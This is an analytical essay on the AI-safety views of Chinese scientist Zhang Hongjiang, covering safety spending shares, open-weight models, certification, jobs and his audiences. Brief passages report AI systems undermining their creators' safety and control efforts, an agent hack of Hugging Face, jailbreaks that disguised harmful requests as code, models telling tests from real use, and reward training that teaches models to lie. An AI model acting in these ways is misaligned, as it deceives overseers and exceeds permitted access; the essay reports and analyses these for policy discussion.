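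Others have proposed different shares. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, suggested 10% of spending, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, suggested that a fifth of researchers should work on safety. Lee's proposal is not directly comparable because it is a share of researchers, not of spending. Computing power takes up much of an AI budget, so a fifth of the researchers could account for much less than a fifth of the money if their colleagues used most of the chips.

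The most ambitious proposal was for companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The Insurance Journal (2023) reported in October 2023 that a group including three Turing Award winners had called for this. The Oxford statement, published a week later with Zhang's signature, calls for leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and for government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The Beijing statement includes the same share. In Venice, the signatories made it a long-term target for independent international research funds.

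Zhang signed a call in March 2024 to spend one third of AI research money on safety, then asked for less than half that share in his own name later the same month. His lower figure is probably the better guide to what he thought practical, since people who sign joint statements often accept details they would not have chosen. There was some reason for caution, because China's AI safety field was too small to absorb a third of the country's AI research money quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and found that 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them.

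### Open models and safety certification

At the same panel, Zhang defended open-source models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. He said safety problems are inevitable in both open and closed models, but open ones are easier to verify and review. He also valued openness because it lets researchers work together while basic questions of method remain unsettled. In the June interview, according to Eulerpool, he called open models such as Meta's Llama highly valuable for academic research.

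He is right about checking, up to a point. Outsiders usually test a closed model through an interface controlled by its owner, who can limit the tests or change the model between them. With the weights, they can run any test, examine the network's internal activity and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. But the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not reveal a model's aims the way reading a program can reveal a bug.

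The main objection is that nobody can recall weights after release. If researchers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the company can fix or withdraw the model. People who have downloaded an open model can keep the faulty version, and anyone with enough skill can train its safeguards away. Open release therefore conflicts with the Oxford statement, which would require governments to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line. The signatories also wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives, but people who mean to misuse a model are unlikely to register it.

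Xue Lan, the policy scholar on the panel, replied that people who intend harm will find a way whether models are open or closed, as they can with biotechnology, so society needs a system for preventing misuse of both. AI Safety in China describes evidence from the same month that closed models were vulnerable too. Researchers disguised harmful requests as computer code and got past the safeguards of all eight models they tested, including the closed GPT-4 and the open Llama 2, more than 80% of the time. But a company can repair a closed model after such a discovery, so opening models may still add risk even though, as Xue argued, closing them is not enough.

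Zhang said, in translation, that "any AI model released should pass safety certifications", which implies, without quite stating it, that certification should come before release. For an open model, that is the last point at which anyone can prevent harm, so an examiner would have to test what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. His rule was stricter than a draft AI law that Chinese legal scholars published that month, which would have exempted free open-source models altogether.

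A certificate's value as evidence would depend on the tests behind it. If a model passes n independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a model that handles a million requests a day. This also assumes that the model behaves the same in use as in testing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) found that models were learning to distinguish the two. The Venice signatories had already concluded that testing alone cannot guarantee safety, so they asked for safety cases and monitoring after release.

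### The lines on deception and self-improvement since 2024

Read literally, Zhang's red line on deception is one that AI has already crossed. In July 2025 the signatories of the fourth IDAIS statement, in Shanghai, wrote that some systems show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list Zhang as a signatory, which may mean only that he did not attend. Self-improvement is harder to judge, because AI now does a good deal of the work of building its successors but still under human direction, which both his line and the Beijing one permit. Governments have moved more slowly than the technology. The Shanghai signatories called for red lines that countries could verify and an international body to coordinate standards, much as the Venice group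 had a year earlier. In 2026 Xi Jinping made what DigiChina's *Forum* describes as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, though it was unclear whether he meant the alignment failures that worry safety researchers.

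## The December 2025 interview and the attention to jobs

In a December 2025 interview, Zhang talked at length about work and inequality but apparently not about extinction. Jany Hejuan Zhao, a business and technology publisher, interviewed him at T-EDGE, an annual conference for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025) is an edited English account with quotations, not a transcript. It contains at least one slip. Zhang appears to equate one megawatt of power with 500,000 AI chips, which would leave only two watts per chip. He almost certainly meant a gigawatt, which is a thousand times as much.

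### What he said about work

Zhang argued that superintelligent AI is the first major technological revolution that could reduce the total number of human jobs. Industrialisation moved people from farms to factories, and computers later moved them into offices. AI is different, he said, because it replaces cognitive skills, which had been humanity's unique advantage. He expected truck drivers, office workers, journalists and junior analysts to lose their jobs without equivalent new ones appearing. He based this on the crossing curves he had described in 2024, but he now thought AI's "IQ" was already passing that of people.

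TMTPost paraphrases Zhang as saying that AI "could" reduce jobs, but quotes him directly as saying that it "is fundamentally eliminating work itself". The quotation is a much larger claim, since an economy could lose a fifth of its jobs and still have plenty of work. Other remarks of his fit the smaller claim better. He thought general-purpose robots were five to ten years away, which would protect much manual work until then. He also told students to develop curiosity and creativity, which he said AI cannot replicate.

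Zhang argued that society can delay technology but cannot stop it, and gave the example of the two million American jobs that depend on truck driving. That figure shows how many people one invention could displace, but it is not evidence of a net loss of jobs, because it is little more than 1% of American jobs and other industries could grow by more than that.

He also predicted "super individuals" and one-person unicorns (start-ups worth over $1 billion). Someone who directs hundreds of AI agents could keep the money a company would once have paid in wages, so the income gap could widen even if total employment did not fall.

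The remedies they discussed were a universal basic income, new taxes and investment accounts for children. TMTPost does not make clear who raised the first two. Zhang praised the accounts, a Trump administration initiative, because they give people a share in the growth of companies instead of a fixed payment. If average income grows 5% a year, a fixed payment falls to 38% of its original value relative to that average after 20 years, whereas a shareholding can keep pace. But the accounts would do little for a truck driver who loses a job now, and small ones would not replace a wage later. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 invested at birth grows to about $3,400 by age 18.

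### Would new work appear?

The usual reply to Zhang is that technology has always created new work. Yang Yudong, the editor-in-chief of the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, made this argument at a Shanghai forum in September 2026. According to Yicai's *AI浪潮下的智能替代与螺旋上升* (2026), he cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones will emerge, a net gain of 78 million. The forecast covers causes of change besides AI.

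History does not settle the matter either. In earlier revolutions people moved into work that machines could not yet do, but Zhang argues that machines will soon do the new work as well. A better answer, from economists, is that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce enough to be worth reserving for the most valuable tasks. This protects employment more than pay. If an AI system can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, a human bookkeeper who offers nothing extra cannot charge much more than that.

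If AI were eliminating work across the economy, output per hour should rise very fast. DoNews' *2026外滩大会，我们该读懂哪些信号？* (2026) reports a more modest estimate from the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. After ten years, output per hour would be about 11% higher than it would otherwise have been. Even if people bought nothing extra with the gain, the economy would need only about 10% fewer hours of work. Zhang's larger claim could come true within that time only if Aghion's estimate is far too low.

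A fall in the amount of work need not mean mass unemployment. Zhang Yaqin, the former Baidu president, told an interviewer that in about ten years people may work only two days a week with no loss of pay (World Internet Conference, 2026). That is 60% less work than a five-day week, but the same reduction could also leave 60% of workers with no job and the rest working full time. The outcome depends on who owns the machines and how governments share out the income, so Zhang Hongjiang's point about redesigning social systems holds even if his forecast is too strong.

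The timing of job losses also matters, because a net gain in jobs by 2030 would not help someone who lost a job in 2027 and could not retrain. QQ's *AI and Jobs* (2026), an article on the views of economists at Singapore Management University, asks whether AI will reduce employment before it has created enough jobs and wealth.

In June 2026 Cai Fang, one of China's leading labour economists, wrote about AI job disruption on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school. He called for much more lifelong training, pensions for all older people whether or not they had paid in, and income support that borrows from universal basic income, according to *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026). He has also warned of an "economic singularity", in which AI replaces jobs and worsens the distribution of income until growth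 suffers, as *The Economic Singularity* (Zhou, 2026) explains.

Hard evidence for Zhang's claim would be a lasting fall in total employment while output kept rising. Another forecast or layoffs in a single occupation would not be enough.

### His other statements of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Zhang spoke at the Bund Summit, a technology conference in Shanghai. Li (2025) reports in *2025外滩大会* that he defended scaling laws, said reasoning models had opened a new scaling curve, and described an "agent economy" in which vast numbers of AI agents trade tasks and information. Li's report includes no warning from him about extreme risk.

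At the same conference a year later, Zhang sounded more hopeful about people's place beside AI. In the headline of Sina Finance's *张宏江表示AI让人类从被替代到被放大* (2026), he says AI takes humans "from being replaced to being amplified". The few lines of text below it are less cheerful. He says there that AI is turning from a tool into a partner, and that people must recover their sense of agency as it comes to resemble "another subject". DoNews also quotes him comparing the most valuable tokens, the units of text that AI models process and companies sell, to Moutai, a Chinese luxury liquor.

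Two weeks later, on 24 September 2026, he talked about human survival again in an interview with Yicai at a forum in Singapore. Cheng Cheng (程程, 2026), in *专访张宏江* ("An interview with Zhang Hongjiang"), quotes him as saying that national interests should all give way to risks to humanity's future survival, and that "zero-sum" thinking about AI is short-sighted. He did not expect countries or companies to restrain themselves, so he wanted international coordination and supervision.

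The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed Zhang, and he feared that AI had already crossed some of the Beijing red lines. He distinguished three dangers: bad people misusing a model, developers building one with malicious intent, and a model with a harmless design causing damage while carrying out a task. He found the last "the most frightening", because such a model can plan its own behaviour without recognising the risks. This partly supplies the explanation missing from Liu's account of the 2024 speech, although Zhang still did not describe how such an accident could lead to extinction.

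He also said that agents' long-term memory and capacity for "self-purification" (自我净化) would bring greater risks. The phrase makes little sense here and is probably a mishearing of 自我进化, "self-evolution", which sounds almost the same. If so, he was still worried about self-improvement.

In 2024 Zhang defended open models as easier to check. In the December 2025 interview he shifted his emphasis and warned that they are easy to modify and carry a higher risk of misuse than closed models, which can be true even if they are easier to check.

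Zhang told Cheng that global spending on AI safety research was far from enough. He recalled that at the Oxford meeting in 2023, a Berkeley professor had asked what share of research money for nuclear plants goes to safety. The professor was probably Russell, and Zhang probably got the 95% figure he used in 2024 from this exchange.

### Did his view change?

The December 2025 account ends with Zhang returning to AI safety and the risk that models trained to earn rewards will develop "lying behaviors". For example, if a checker rewards an AI system for reporting that a program works, but cannot always tell when the program doesn't, training can reinforce false reports. The account does not mention extinction, loss of control or red lines, but deception was one of Zhang's red lines in 2024, so he had kept at least part of his earlier concern.

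Nothing Zhang said suggests that he had become less worried about extinction by late 2025 and that the Hugging Face hack revived his fear, though this is possible. His interest in jobs was not new, since the 2024 panel published by ChinaTalk had discussed which ones AI would replace first. He had told the China Development Forum that month that a self-improving system would be more frightening than mass unemployment, and he did not withdraw that statement in December 2025.

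The interviewers' questions explain more of the difference between the two interviews. Zhao's conversation with Zhang covered Google's rivalry with OpenAI, electricity, robotics start-ups and career advice, which suit a business audience. Cheng interviewed Zhang two months after a famous AI accident and asked how governments should regulate the technology.

Editing may explain some of the rest. Yicai published its September interview in two versions. The English one, Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), is much shorter and leaves out Zhang's warning about open models and the list of three dangers. People who read only English would not know that his emphasis on open models had shifted. TMTPost may have cut just as much from the December conversation, though there is no sign that Zhang mentioned extinction in it.

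The interview questions probably explain most of the difference, and editing explains some of it. The IDAIS page does not label him as a signatory of the July 2025 Shanghai statement, but it labels hardly anyone that way, so the missing label is not evidence of a change.

### Foreign audiences and official lines

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three scientists whose statements were mostly in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and not promoted abroad. It therefore rejects the idea that these three warn about AI to reassure or mislead foreigners, as some Western readers suspect of Chinese experts. It does suggest that some experts may speak up to look farsighted, especially if their interest is recent and lacks substance. Zhang's interest dates from at least 2021, but he has offered little detail about how a catastrophe would happen.

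His choice of venues does not fit the suspicion well either.

| Occasion | Main audience | Reported remarks on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, June 2023 | Foreign readers | Smarter models can make things safer |
| China Development Forum, March 2024 | Chinese officials and foreign executives | AI may lead to human extinction |
| Beijing panel, March 2024 | Chinese speakers | Extinction is a reason to spend more on safety |
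| Financial Times, June 2024 | Foreign readers | Four red lines |
| Bund Summit, September 2025 | Chinese technology industry | None |
| T-EDGE, December 2025 | Entrepreneurs and investors | Models may learn to deceive |
| Bund Summit, September 2026 | Chinese technology industry | None |
| Yicai, September 2026 | Chinese readers | Human survival comes before national interests |

Zhang made his most reassuring remark to WIRED and his bluntest warnings in Chinese. What he says seems to depend more on the subject of the event than on the nationality of the audience, since he has talked about survival at events on policy or safety and about business at industry conferences.

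Chinese experts work within limits, and the same essay notes that the Party sometimes uses prominent people as mouthpieces. But experts have more freedom where the leadership has not settled its policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Zhang had said much the same more than two and a half years earlier, so he was not repeating *Qiushi*, although the government had given him the platform.

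Censorship is also a poor explanation for Zhang's silence on extinction in December 2025. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. About 85% were neutral in tone, and they openly discussed the loss of human control. They tended to soften or omit rivalry with the United States and criticism of the Communist Party. A few weeks after Zhang's interview, People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation with Zeng Yi, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

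Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, doubts that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. He points to Chinese technical standards that took effect in November 2025. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two only praised government policy, and the third recommended some programmes but added similar praise.

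His evidence concerns the state and the companies it regulates, while Zhang's red lines concern deception, weapons and self-improvement, not political speech. But the evidence does show a problem with Zhang's call for more money. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and Yicai Global's headline translated it as "security". A government could respond to Zhang's call by paying for better political filters. Zhang asked specifically for tests of models' reliability and safety, which makes the meaning narrower but still ambiguous.

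### His interests as an investor

As a partner in an investment firm, Zhang has reasons to speak well of the industry. He told Cheng that AI infrastructure is not a bubble, because data centres will be the foundation of the next digital age and their share of GDP is no higher than that of railways in the nineteenth century. This is weak reassurance, because many people who invested in railways lost their money even though the railways were very useful.

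Those interests do not fully explain his warnings. Predicting that AI will soon outdo people at most things can attract investment as well as cause alarm, but he also asks companies to put more resources into testing and less into capability, which would cost the industry money. In December he also said that the robotics bubble is bigger in China than in the United States, an awkward claim for a Chinese venture investor. His optimism about investment and his fear for human survival both rest on his belief that AI will keep improving quickly, so he could sincerely hold both.
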